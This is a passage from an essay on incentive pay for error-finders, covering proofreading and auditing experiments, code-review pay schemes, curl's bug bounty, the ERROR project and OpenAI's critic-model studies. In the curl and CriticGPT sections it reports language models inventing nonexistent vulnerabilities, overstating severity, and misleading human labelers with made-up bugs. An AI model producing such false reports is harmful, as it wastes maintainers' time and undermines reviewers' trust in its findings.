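The researchers also compared bonuses of $0.05, $0.50 and $1 for reaching the 75% target. The five-cent bonus had little effect. Across all the amounts, participants found about 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar, though the gains were smaller when the bonus was already large.

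This pattern could explain why earlier studies of online workers seemed to conflict. Ho and colleagues point to an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen that compared 14 incentive schemes and found little difference in quality, but its bonuses were only three cents on a fee of 30 cents. Yin, Chen and Sun found that the size of a bonus made no difference, but their smallest bonus was four times the basic fee and they had no group without a bonus. The bonuses in the first study may have been too small to change anyone's behaviour, while those in the second may all have been large enough to do so.

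Very small payments can make people perform worse. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough payment per correct answer improved their scores, but students who received a tiny payment did worse than students who received none. Some psychologists think that a trivial sum weakens the motives people already had, such as pride in doing well, though others dispute this. A token bonus for skilled review work might therefore make reviewers do worse too.

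### What workers believe about being paid

A guaranteed fee should not affect effort in the standard economic model of employment, because a worker gets the money either way. To explain why raising the flat fee helped, Ho and colleagues added workers' doubts about being paid. Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which costs the worker both the fee and part of her approval rating. In their model, a worker chooses the quality *q* that maximizes

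*U*(*q*) = *p* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

where *p* is the basic fee, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is what the work costs her in time and effort. The two probabilities are her own beliefs about whether work of that quality will earn each payment, and they may be wrong.

Suppose she can skim the article or read it carefully, and careful reading takes extra effort that she values at $0.30. She thinks the employer is 70% likely to accept skimmed work and 95% likely to accept careful work. She also thinks she has a 10% chance of earning a threshold bonus if she skims and a 60% chance if she reads carefully. The offers then compare as follows.

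| Offer | Expected gain from reading carefully | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.125 | Skims |
| $0.50, guaranteed | $0 | Skims |
| $1.50 | $0.375 | Reads carefully |
| $0.50 plus a $0.05 threshold bonus | $0.15 | Skims |
| $0.50 plus a $1 threshold bonus | $0.625 | Reads carefully |

In the model, a higher flat fee works because the worker has more to lose if the employer rejects her work. The model also explains the poor result with the "5 typos" target. If she can find five typos by skimming, careful reading barely improves her chance of the bonus.

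Judging by the differences in the first table, workers who had the guarantee found about 1.5 more typos if they also received the unconditional dollar. This fits the model badly, because the dollar should have no effect on these workers if the guarantee removes all doubt about payment. Perhaps they didn't fully believe the guarantee, or thought it covered the fee and not the bonus. They may also have worked harder out of gratitude.

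In a different task, Ho and colleagues tested whether gratitude for a surprise bonus makes people work better. They offered some workers $1.50 from the start. They offered others $0.50, then added a surprise dollar after they had accepted. The two groups did about equally well, so the surprise itself made no difference. But both groups may have been grateful for good pay, which this comparison can't detect. The model is therefore a plausible but probably incomplete account of why flat pay affects effort.

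### Where extra effort helps

The same researchers also tried bonuses on three other tasks.

| Task | Does more time go with better work? | Effect of a $1 threshold bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | Better |
| Comparing pairs of images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No significant difference |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No significant difference |

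The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers without a bonus got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little room to improve. The speech was hard, and workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, but none of the three bonus targets (80%, 85% and 90%) raised this significantly. Someone who can't make out a word may not do any better by listening again.

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot with flat pay before offering a bonus. If people who take longer do no better, a bonus is unlikely to help. In an earlier review of 74 papers, mostly on laboratory experiments, Camerer and Hogarth similarly concluded that performance pay helps in tasks where extra effort improves the result.

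The pilot is cheap but can be misleading. Careful people may take longer and find more errors, but paying a careless person to take longer may not make her careful. Four tasks are also too few to establish the rule. If the rule holds, a bonus might improve error detection less among journal reviewers than among proofreaders, because the *BMJ* reviewers who spent more time did not reliably find more errors.

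### Whether bonuses bring false alarms

Ho and colleagues counted the true typos workers found but gave no figures for false corrections. A worker who reported 15 typos and 40 correctly spelled words would score the same as one who reported only the 15 typos. False corrections were probably rare, since a worker in doubt can check a spelling, but the proofreading results alone can't show whether the bonus changed the share of reported typos that were real.

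Their image task gives better evidence on this point. Workers judged whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Ten pairs were identical and ten contained a small difference, but workers didn't know these numbers. The identical pairs served as clean controls, because workers lost a point for calling one of them different.

Reporting more hunches would not have helped much. Suppose a worker has spotted the difference in five of 20 pairs and sees nothing wrong with the other 15, though five of those actually differ. If she calls all 15 identical, she scores 15 out of 20. If she instead picks three of the 15 at random and calls them different, she can expect to gain one point and lose two. Her hunches may be somewhat better than random, but looking longer is a much surer way to improve her score.

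Workers who could earn $1 for getting 80% of the pairs right scored higher than every other group, including those who received $1.50 unconditionally. The gain therefore probably came from more searching, not from a greater willingness to report errors. This is the study's best evidence that a bonus can make people more thorough, but false alarms counted against the bonus, and a bonus without that penalty might have had a different effect.

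Experiments on visual search show that payment can also counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. *Homo economicus in visual search* (Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona, 2009) asked people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often the object appeared and how much people gained for detecting it or lost for missing it. Larger rewards for detection offset the drop in the detection rate when the object was rare. A model in which people maximize their expected reward predicted the results accurately, and people learned the best strategy quickly. A later study, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, also reports that reward reduces the effect of rarity.

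People may have detected more because they reported things they were less sure of, not because they searched better. The extra false alarms this would produce may be acceptable in cancer screening, where a missed tumour does far more harm than another scan. They are a bigger problem in code review, where an engineer has to investigate every false report.

Navalpakkam and colleagues concluded that people respond to rewards optimally, while the experiments on tones and dots in the previous section found that people adjust too little. Navalpakkam's group attributes such conflicts to earlier researchers' assumption that twice the payment feels twice as good. This could explain part of the difference. The best reporting threshold depends on the logarithm of the ratio between payoffs, so if a fourfold reward feels only twice as good, people should shift their threshold half as far. But in Locke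 and Robinson's reanalysis of the tone experiment, healthy participants shifted about a third as far as the formula requires. For that to be optimal, a fourfold reward would have to feel only about 1.6 times as good, which is a large reduction for the small sums paid in a laboratory.

Money may also make people try harder without making them search in better places. Nowakowska et al. studied whether people look at the parts of an image where they most need sharp central vision. Practice improved their search strategies, but a financial incentive did not. Similarly, a reviewer offered a bonus could spend another hour on a paper's introduction when the serious errors are in its methods.

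### Auditors rewarded for checking

A per-error bonus pays nothing for a thorough check that finds no error. Auditors make many such checks, because serious misstatements in company accounts are rare. The working paper *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* tested what happens when a manager rewards a justified check that found nothing. The reward was a good performance rating, which affects raises and promotions, rather than a cash payment.

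The participants were 112 auditors from an international accounting firm, with almost three years' experience on average. Each read a case in which they had questioned a client's depreciation figures and done extra work. The extra work found no error, annoyed the client and went over budget. Half then read that their manager had rated this work "Exceeded Expectations", and the other half read "Met Expectations", which auditors do not regard as a reward.

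All the auditors next examined the client's sales, which had grown by 9%. Other measures, such as the number of customers and employees, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version of the case. Rising sales deserve a closer look when a company has lost 41% of its customers, and the auditors had to decide whether to investigate.

Without the reward, 35% of auditors chose to investigate the mildest warning sign and 70% the most severe. With the reward, the share was about the same however severe the sign was, and only 44% investigated the most severe one. The auditors with the reward did recognize that the figures conflicted, so the reward had apparently raised the amount of evidence they needed before acting without affecting what they noticed.

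The researchers' explanation is that auditors know such rewards are rare, so someone who has just received one doesn't expect another and avoids a second costly investigation to keep her good standing. In support of this, rewarded auditors expected their manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they rated it themselves, while auditors without a reward expected their manager to rate it higher.

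The evidence for this explanation has two weaknesses. First, each version of the case had only about 18 readers, so the difference between 70% and 44% comes from a few people. Second, the two groups investigated about equally often across all versions, and the harmful effect appeared when the researchers accounted for how highly the auditors thought the rating would place them among their peers. The researchers measured this belief but did not assign it at random, so other differences between the auditors could have influenced the result.

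Frequent rewards seem to work better. Auditors in the study whose real supervisors had rewarded justified but fruitless checks were more motivated to investigate. A history of rewards for checks that found a misstatement had no such benefit. In the published version, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2021) expanded the work to three experiments and again found that a reward could backfire. However, auditors became less averse to risk and more sceptical when a supervisor consistently rewarded justified but fruitless checks. According to NC State's *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (2021), Brazel concluded that auditors need to feel supported when they pursue a warning sign, or they will learn at work to avoid it.

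These results are about a manager's praise in a fictional case, so they are weak evidence of how auditors would respond to $50 per error. But they suggest a problem with paying people only for the errors they find when errors are rare. A critic may search well for weeks, earn nothing, and conclude that searching isn't worth her time.

False alarms can discourage checking too. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) had practising auditors respond to warning signs from data analysis software. The auditors were less sceptical when the software had a higher rate of false positives. A bonus that produces many false reports could therefore do lasting damage by making readers take real ones less seriously.

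### Code reviewers

The closest experiment to a paid code review had 67 participants from the computer science faculty of a German university. Bershadskyy et al. (2025), in *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation*, planted three bugs in a short Java program for sorting and searching. Participants ticked the lines they thought were wrong. They knew that the program misbehaved but not how many bugs it contained, and each received one of three payment schemes at random:

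- **Flat pay.** A fixed sum, whatever they found.
- **Team bonus.** A fixed €25 plus €2.50 for each bug that the other people in the session found on average.
- **All or nothing.** A fixed sum and a large bonus for finding all three bugs, with deductions for time spent and for every line ticked. The researchers meant this to imitate the motives of unpaid open-source developers, who value a working program but give up time for it.

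The researchers scored participants with F1, a measure that combines catch rate and precision:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of bugs found, *FP* the number of sound lines wrongly ticked and *FN* the number of bugs missed. Someone who finds one bug, misses two and ticks three sound lines scores 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Scheme | Participants | Average F1 | Average time |
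|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 22 | 0.26 | 16 min 22 s |
| Team bonus | 23 | 0.15 | 20 min 39 s |
| All or nothing | 22 | 0.16 | 12 min 25 s |

People on flat pay did best, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. But none of the differences in F1 was statistically significant, and the groups were so small that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation. Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues (2022) had warned in their research plan that a significant result was unlikely. The experiment does not show whether performance pay helps or harms code review.

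The time people spent is more informative. People on the all-or-nothing scheme left significantly earlier than people with the team bonus, as one would expect when each minute reduced their pay. They also found few bugs. Some may have decided that finding all three was unrealistic, like the proofreaders with the 100% target. Deducting pay for time works against thoroughness in any case, because people who stayed longer tended to get higher F1 scores. That correlation also suggests that extra effort may help in code review, although it has the same weakness as the one for proofreading.

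The team bonus gave participants no financial reason to search, because only other people's finds raised their pay. Yet they stayed longest and reported somewhat more worry and distress. Bershadskyy et al. suggest that they felt responsible for their colleagues' earnings. If so, the pressure made them stay longer but did not visibly improve their reviews.

None of the three schemes paid people for each bug they found themselves, and such pay seems to be rare in ordinary software work. In a survey Bershadskyy et al. ran before the experiment, none of 30 practitioners said their employer paid a bonus for the quality of their own work, such as one for each bug correctly identified. Twelve said they would like such a bonus.

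No published randomized experiment appears to have paid expert reviewers of code or text a separate bonus for each error they found. Bershadskyy et al. knew of no earlier experiment on how financial incentives affect how well developers review code, and none of the trials of journal reviewers that Bruce and colleagues collected tested payment for errors. Ho and colleagues came closest with text, but their workers only had to recognize misspellings and received a single bonus for reaching a target. A bonus for each error might have raised the catch rate by more than 6.5 points, but it might equally have led to more false reports, which nobody counted.

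## Open bounties and the cost of checking claims

People who run bug bounties have to review every claim, true or false, and some have published how many they rejected. Their figures come from programs that offer real rewards, and include the work of skilled researchers. But nobody assigned the rewards at random, so it is hard to tell what effect the money had.

### From report to payment

A bounty begins when the owner of a program announces which software people may test and what they can earn. Someone who finds a bug usually reports it privately, often through a platform such as HackerOne, so that attackers don't learn of it before it is fixed. The owner's security team decides whether the bug is a vulnerability. If it is, they rate its severity, fix it, warn users and approve the reward.

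Rewards often rise with severity. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pays 2ˢ Swiss francs for a bug that scores *s* on CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs from 0 to 10. A bug scoring 4 earns 16 francs, and one scoring 9 earns 512. Each extra point doubles the reward, so reporters can earn much more by exaggerating a bug's severity.

People who reported problems to curl often exaggerated their severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, said in a talk that "every report is labeled critical", according to LWN, a Linux and open-source news site. He has also written that researchers almost never understate a problem.

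Checking a report can take much longer than writing one. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that three or four of the seven members of curl's security team worked on each report. Each spent perhaps half an hour on it, and sometimes as long as three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time.

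The cost of each genuine find depends heavily on the confirmation rate, the share of reports that the team confirms as vulnerabilities.

| Confirmation rate | Reports per confirmed vulnerability | Hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 10 to 80 |
| 5% | 20 | 30 to 240 |

The average reward at curl was about $1,160. If an hour of a programmer's time is worth $50, even 30 hours of checking costs $1,500, so at a 5% confirmation rate the checking costs more than the reward. A separate project, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards, and HackerOne hosted the programme for free, but curl's own team did the checking, and reporters who sent false claims didn't have to pay for it.

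### The curl bounty, 2019 to 2026

curl started its bounty in April 2019. In the early years, somewhat more than 15% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities. By July 2025 reporters had found 81 of them and earned over $90,000, and Stenberg wrote that he had considered the programme a success.

But only about 5% of the reports from the first half of 2025 were genuine. Stenberg classed about 20% as "AI slop", meaning reports in which a language model had described a problem that didn't exist. This obvious slop can't explain the whole decline, because without it the confirmation rate would have been 5 in 80, or about 6%, which is far below 15%. Most of the bad reports looked like human work, although Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people who sent them too.

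The last weeks were no better. In *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, Stenberg described receiving seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. The project had already received twenty reports that year.

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. The project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. In his post *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg complained of AI slop, worse reports from people, and reporters who would argue at length that a find was critical but wouldn't help to fix it.

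He also suggested that researchers might have found the easy bugs in the first five years, which alone would lower the confirmation rate. If people sent 85 mistaken reports every year while the number of genuine ones fell from 15 to 5, the rate would drop from 15% to under 6% without anyone becoming more careless. This cannot be the main explanation at curl, however, because the number of reports more than doubled in 2025. Events in 2026 also showed that people with better tools could still find plenty of vulnerabilities in the code.

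### Separating the reward from AI

When curl stopped paying for reports, it also stopped using HackerOne and asked people to report through GitHub, which hosts its code. Reports fell substantially, but Stenberg could not tell whether the missing reward or the move had caused this. The project found GitHub's system inadequate and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a reward. The reports soon came back, as he described in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

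| Period | Reward | Use of AI | Number of reports | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Yes | Little at first | Baseline | Over 15% in most years |
| 2025 | Yes | Common, often poor | More than double | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Unknown | Much lower | Not published |
| March and April 2026 | No | Almost universal, mostly good | About double 2025 | 15% to 16% |

Neither the reward nor AI alone can explain the fall in quality. curl had offered rewards for years before the confirmation rate collapsed. In the spring of 2026, the rate was as high as before the collapse, even though almost every report involved AI.

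The reward and language models could have caused the damage together. Under the reporting rule for a critic who faces no penalty, a report is worth sending if its chance of acceptance exceeds the cost of producing it divided by the reward. Suppose a researcher values her time at $30 an hour and needs five hours to investigate a suspicion and write it up. With a reward of $1,160, she should send the report if it has more than a 13% chance of acceptance. If a language model cuts the work to ten minutes, the threshold falls to 0.4%, so almost any report is worth sending for the same reward.

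Other projects' experience complicates this explanation. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including those for the programming language Ruby and the web tools Node and Rails. In the year when curl's reports rose sharply, the other programmes' reports stayed mostly flat or declined slightly, although their reporters had access to the same language models and could also earn money. Stenberg suspects that the reward was a big part of curl's problem, but he says he doesn't know why the problem was worse for curl than for the others.

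Better models probably account for most of the recovery. Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had also begun to receive many good reports, and people from more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, Ruby and the Linux kernel. These projects are unlikely to have all just stopped paying bounties. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer, but the replies make the end of curl's bounty look less important as a cause.

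Ending the reward may still have discouraged people who sent invented bugs hoping to be paid. To measure that effect, someone would have to offer rewards for a random subset of similar projects over the same months, so that everyone had the same models and platforms.

Some people evidently kept reporting real vulnerabilities to curl after it stopped paying bounties. One remaining incentive was public credit, since a published vulnerability carries the finder's name. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find security bugs, announced that it had found six of the 18 vulnerabilities that curl disclosed with its June 2026 release, twice as many as any other AI company. Such publicity is worth far more to a company than a typical curl bounty.

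The improvement in quality did not reduce the team's work. For every 100 reports the team received in 2025, it received about 200 in the same length of time in spring 2026. It confirmed about five of the 100 and about 30 of the 200. The share confirmed tripled, but the number rejected rose from about 95 to about 170. In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote in late May that reports were arriving at more than one a day and took up almost all his working days. The project refused vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could recover.

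### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Many of the reports that curl rejected in 2026 were true. About 43% described what the team calls "just a bug", a real fault with no significant effect on security. In a batch of 200 reports, about 86 would be ordinary bugs and roughly 84 would be neither bugs nor vulnerabilities. For a security team, a true report of an ordinary bug is something like a nitpick, though a user might be glad to have the bug fixed.

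At the end of October 2026, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in important open-source code. On 5 November, Anthropic sent the project 45 findings, rating 44 low in severity and one medium. The curl team read them all, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, published the verdicts in a post titled *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

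| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 (7%) |
| Completely wrong | 1 (2%) |

Precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count, but 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that far too many findings were labeled vulnerabilities. One report was dangerous because its suggested fix would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the report described.

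We can't infer the effect of a bounty from these findings, because Anthropic was running a scan that curl had asked for. We also can't infer that reports got worse after the spring, when the rate was 15% to 16%, because the team had since decided to raise its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. It classed some problems as ordinary bugs that it would once have accepted as vulnerabilities. Precision can fall because an overworked adjudicator becomes stricter, even if the critics are as good as before.

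Even reports that are correct but minor take time. When Stenberg published the verdicts, eleven of the bugs still needed attention. He thought it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. But in September an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Someone who ignored every report from this source because nine in ten weren't vulnerabilities would have missed it.

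The curl team sometimes reverses its first verdict. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg said he had confirmed a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then retracted it as just a bug. Other verdicts depend on what curl's documentation says. According to a passage by Stenberg quoted on the blog mjtsai, the team confirmed one of the five claims from an AI scan in May, classed another as just a bug, and called the other three false positives because the documentation already described the shortcomings. The software did behave as those three claims described, so someone using a different rule could have counted them as true.

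### Ways to reduce bad reports

Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little. Banning people didn't work well, because they could open a new account the next day.

Loss of reputation has the same weakness. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as "not applicable", which matters to an established researcher but hardly at all to someone with a new account. Most people who report a vulnerability to curl have never reported anything to it before. Limits on reports per person also do little if too many reports arrive because many people each send one or two.

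A refundable deposit would also affect newcomers. A reporter with a 5% chance of earning $1,160 can expect $58 on average, before counting the effort of writing the report. Losing a $61 deposit if the claim was false would cancel almost all of that gain, so she could no longer expect to profit once that effort was counted. A reporter who was 30% sure of her find would still gain about $305 on average, so the deposit would discourage hopeless reports but not most doubtful but reasonable ones.

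The calculation holds only if people know how likely they are to be right. Stenberg thought that many of the people who sent bad reports in 2025 believed they were helping, because marketing had misled them about what AI could do. A deposit wouldn't deter them until they had lost one. He also objected that international payments and refunds would create more work and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine finds, and curl never introduced one.

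Requiring proof is a more direct way to reduce the work of checking. Stenberg asks reporters for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem when the team runs it. A claim about nonexistent code can't pass this test. Reproducers used to be hard to write, but reporters can now get one from a language model with a prompt or two. A reproducer can show that something odd happens, but the team still has to decide whether it threatens anyone's security.

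Parker and colleagues took this idea further in the Build It, Break It, Fix It contest. A computer could run every claim, so rejecting one that exposed no bug took little human effort. Scoring by defect also gave programmers a reason to show which failing tests came from the same defect. This worked because everyone was building to the same written specification. curl's behaviour, by contrast, has built up over almost thirty years, and many of the project's disputes are about what the software ought to do.

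Since 26 October 2026, the project has told people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that anyone can help assess them. Attackers can also read these reports, which Stenberg accepts because the problems are not severe. The change lets more people assess reports without discouraging anyone from submitting them, but it doesn't make any single report quicker to check.

### Paying invited critics

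A payer can avoid having too many claims to check by choosing the critics. In the Red Team Challenge of 2020, Nicholas Coles, Leo Tiokhin, Daniël Lakens and colleagues paid a small group of scientists to look for faults in an unpublished study before it went ahead. Each critic received a flat fee plus a payment for every critical problem they found. A neutral arbiter decided which problems were critical, so the decision didn't rest with the critics, who would earn more for each one, or the study's authors, who might be embarrassed.

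The ERROR project at the University of Bern applies a similar scheme to published research. The psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues started it in February 2024 to look for errors in influential papers, at first in psychology and related fields. It has a four-year budget of 250,000 Swiss francs, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, and pays reviewers up to 1,000 francs to check a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for errors they find. The largest bonuses are for errors that lead to a major correction or a retraction. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports that reviewers who find nothing still receive $285, or about 250 francs.

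The budget limits the size of the rewards. The project planned to check at least 100 papers, which leaves 2,500 francs for each. Horizons' *PEER REVIEW* (2024) reports that a reviewer receives 1,000 francs and the authors receive 250 for taking part, so an average of 1,250 francs per paper remains for bonuses. Half the papers could therefore earn the maximum bonus if the other half earned none and the project had no other expenses.

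Authors have to agree to the check, because only they can supply the data and code behind many papers. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, they are also paid if their work proves reliable. This encourages cooperation but probably attracts authors who are already confident in their work. ERROR's papers may therefore be less likely to contain serious errors than influential papers in general.

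One of the first reviews concerned a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, who discussed it with Russell Poldrack in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. The review found errors, but the journal's editor decided none warranted a correction. As at curl, a critic can be right about a fault and still fail to convince the person in charge that it matters. Counting corrections would therefore make the reviewers look less productive than counting errors would.

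*Science* reported in April 2026 that ERROR was short of reviewers. Its rates may be too low for the work involved. If a proper check of a paper's data and code takes 40 hours, the maximum base pay is 25 francs an hour. The largest bonus would raise that to 87.50 francs, but it isn't guaranteed. Reviewers also need specialist skills and a willingness to criticise colleagues, which a higher fee might not supply. curl had more reporters than it could handle because anyone could enter with little preparation, whereas far fewer people can or will do the complete examination that ERROR requires.

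### Why a bounty does not give a catch rate

The reports and the verdicts on them give a bounty's precision but not its catch rate. Two bounties that each have 15 confirmed reports out of 100 have the same precision, even if one covers software with 20 vulnerabilities and the other covers software with 200.

Later discoveries can set an upper limit on the catch rate. The May scan that led to one confirmed vulnerability used Anthropic's Mythos model. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. If all 18 were in the code that Mythos scanned, its catch rate was at most one in 18, or about 6%, although its precision was one in five.

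The same method gives an upper limit on the share of vulnerabilities people found during the bounty. Three of the releases after it ended, in April, June and October 2026, fixed 8, 18 and 22 vulnerabilities, or 48 in total. If all 48 were already in the code when the bounty ended, people had found at most 64% (87 of 135) during its seven years. Some of the 48 may have been newer, but Stenberg found in 2026 that the typical age of curl's vulnerabilities at discovery had not begun to fall. The limit will drop as people find more old bugs, so it is a poor guide to how many remain.

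Planting bugs inside a bounty would give an immediate estimate of the share of bugs that researchers find. Suppose a company plants 20 bugs in a program before offering it to outside researchers, and pays the same for planted and native bugs. The researchers send 60 reports, of which 8 describe planted bugs, 10 describe native ones and 42 are invalid. Precision is 18/60, or 30%, and the catch rate is 8/20, or 40%. If native bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the program contained about 25 native bugs, of which about 15 remain. Without the planted bugs, the company would know only that 10 of 52 reports were valid.

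Planted bugs would also test the people who judge the reports. If they don't know which bugs are planted, the company can count how often they reject a correct report of a planted bug. The company could also send them a few invented claims, though a team already short of time may resent the extra work.

curl would be a poor place to try this. Its source code is public, so a critic could find every planted bug by comparing the altered version with the original, and a planted bug that slipped into a release could reach billions of devices. The method suits new code that nobody outside the company has seen, provided the company removes the bugs before release.

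Even then, the result would show how thorough the crowd was, not any one critic. If nobody reports a planted bug, fifty researchers may have looked and missed it, or nobody may have opened that file. The company could learn more by having researchers register and record which parts they examined.

ERROR would allow a more exact test, because the project knows who is checking each paper and pays for a full examination. If the authors and reviewers consented, it could plant errors in a private copy of the analysis code, then reveal them once the reviewer submitted a report. It would have to pay the usual bonus for planted errors and keep them out of the published review.

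## People and models tested on the same planted errors

Two years before the CriticGPT study, OpenAI researchers tested model critics on errors planted in summaries rather than code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers, who write and rate training material for language models, to summarize one aspect of a passage, include a flaw that would be hard to detect, and write down what the flaw was. Other labelers then listed as many faults as they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could copy with one click and edit.

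| Measure | Working alone | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the planter judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Each catch rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Precision barely changed, but the number of invalid critiques rose. The figures imply about 0.23 per summary without help and 0.39 with it, an increase of about 70%.

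The labelers working alone missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. But they were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may have led some to stop early. The description of the experiment mentions no reward for finding the flaw.

Labelers who saw the model's critiques spent about as long on each summary as those who did not, so they did not find more flaws by working much longer. Once a critique described them, labelers evidently understood many flaws that people working alone had missed. A bonus might have helped people find some of these flaws without the model, though recognizing a flaw that somebody has described is easier than finding it.

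This experiment compared people with and without help, but it did not compare people against the model working alone. In a separate test on ordinary summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that the model's critiques were substantially less helpful than people's.

### CriticGPT and the contractors

By 2024, models were better than people at catching bugs in short pieces of code. In the CriticGPT study, CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The contractors, who also produced training data for ChatGPT, had no obvious handicaps. They knew Python well, spent about fifty minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline an example, but did so only 4% of the time.

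The contractors produced far fewer nitpicks and false alarms. McAleese and colleagues report these results for answers containing bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, not for the code with planted bugs, so readers can't weigh the models' lead in catching planted bugs against their false alarms on the same code. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time, which is a much smaller lead than the models had in catching planted bugs.

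The researchers also tested teams by giving contractors CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. The contractors often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and false alarms, though more than critiques the contractors wrote alone.

Raters preferred critiques from contractors working with CriticGPT to those from unaided contractors 60% of the time, but CriticGPT alone did at least as well. The contractors' deletions made the critiques more accurate but did not noticeably raise their overall ratings. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), bugs that the model had invented also sometimes misled people into making labeling mistakes.

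In another experiment, with much harder problems, critiques from an early model critic made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy. The contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was lopsided, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, but the critic had only one to find the bug in a wrong solution.

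### Which causes pay could change

McAleese and colleagues attributed missed bugs more to short reviews than to gaps in specialist knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs. Of these three factors, a bonus for each error found would most directly affect the length of reviews.

But the time the contractors took is evidence that they didn't merely skim. Most of the code was short, and fifty minutes is a long time to spend on a few dozen lines. If they spent most of that time searching, many may have found nearly all the errors they could. However, the fifty minutes cover the whole task, including writing the critique, and someone paid by the hour has no reason to hurry.

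A bonus can do less to make up for missing knowledge. It could get a contractor to look up an unfamiliar Python library in the manual, but it can't give her the knowledge that comes from years of using it. A higher fee might attract specialists who would not otherwise take the job. The catch rate would then rise because different people were doing the work, so the increase would be weak evidence of how hard the original contractors were trying.

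How hard a bug is to find depends partly on how much time the tester has. If a bug appears only with an unusual input, a contractor who tests thirty inputs has a better chance of finding it than one who tests five. For other bugs, more time may help as little as listening again helped the workers who transcribed accented speech.

The study describes a different incentive, spot checks, in which more experienced reviewers checked a median of 14% of each contractor's rating tasks. If OpenAI checked the bug reviews in the same way, contractors had more reason to avoid false claims than to avoid missing bugs, because a checker can see a false claim on the page but notices a missed bug only if she finds it herself. Suppose a checker recognizes 80% of the false claims and finds 30% of the missed bugs in the work she checks. With 14% of the work checked, she would expose about 11% of all false claims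 and 4% of all missed bugs. A contractor who wants to keep her job would then have reason to leave out doubtful comments. This would produce the few comments, few false alarms and many missed bugs seen in the results, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

CriticGPT's training, by contrast, included something like a bonus. Contractors rated its critiques while looking at a description of the inserted bug, and OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict such ratings. OpenAI then adjusted CriticGPT over many rounds to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT therefore received constant feedback that favoured catching inserted bugs, while the contractors are not known to have received any.

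This difference can't explain the whole gap, because ordinary ChatGPT had no training on inserted bugs and still caught many more than the contractors did. A bonus would have had to improve the contractors' results a lot for them to catch as many.

### The length setting

OpenAI can make CriticGPT report more or less without retraining it, by changing how it chooses among drafts. The procedure, called Force Sampling Beam Search, has four steps:

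1. The program forces the critic to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, and collects four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The critic adds another quotation and comment to each of these in four different ways. The program again keeps the best two, and repeats this step until it has completed four rounds in all.
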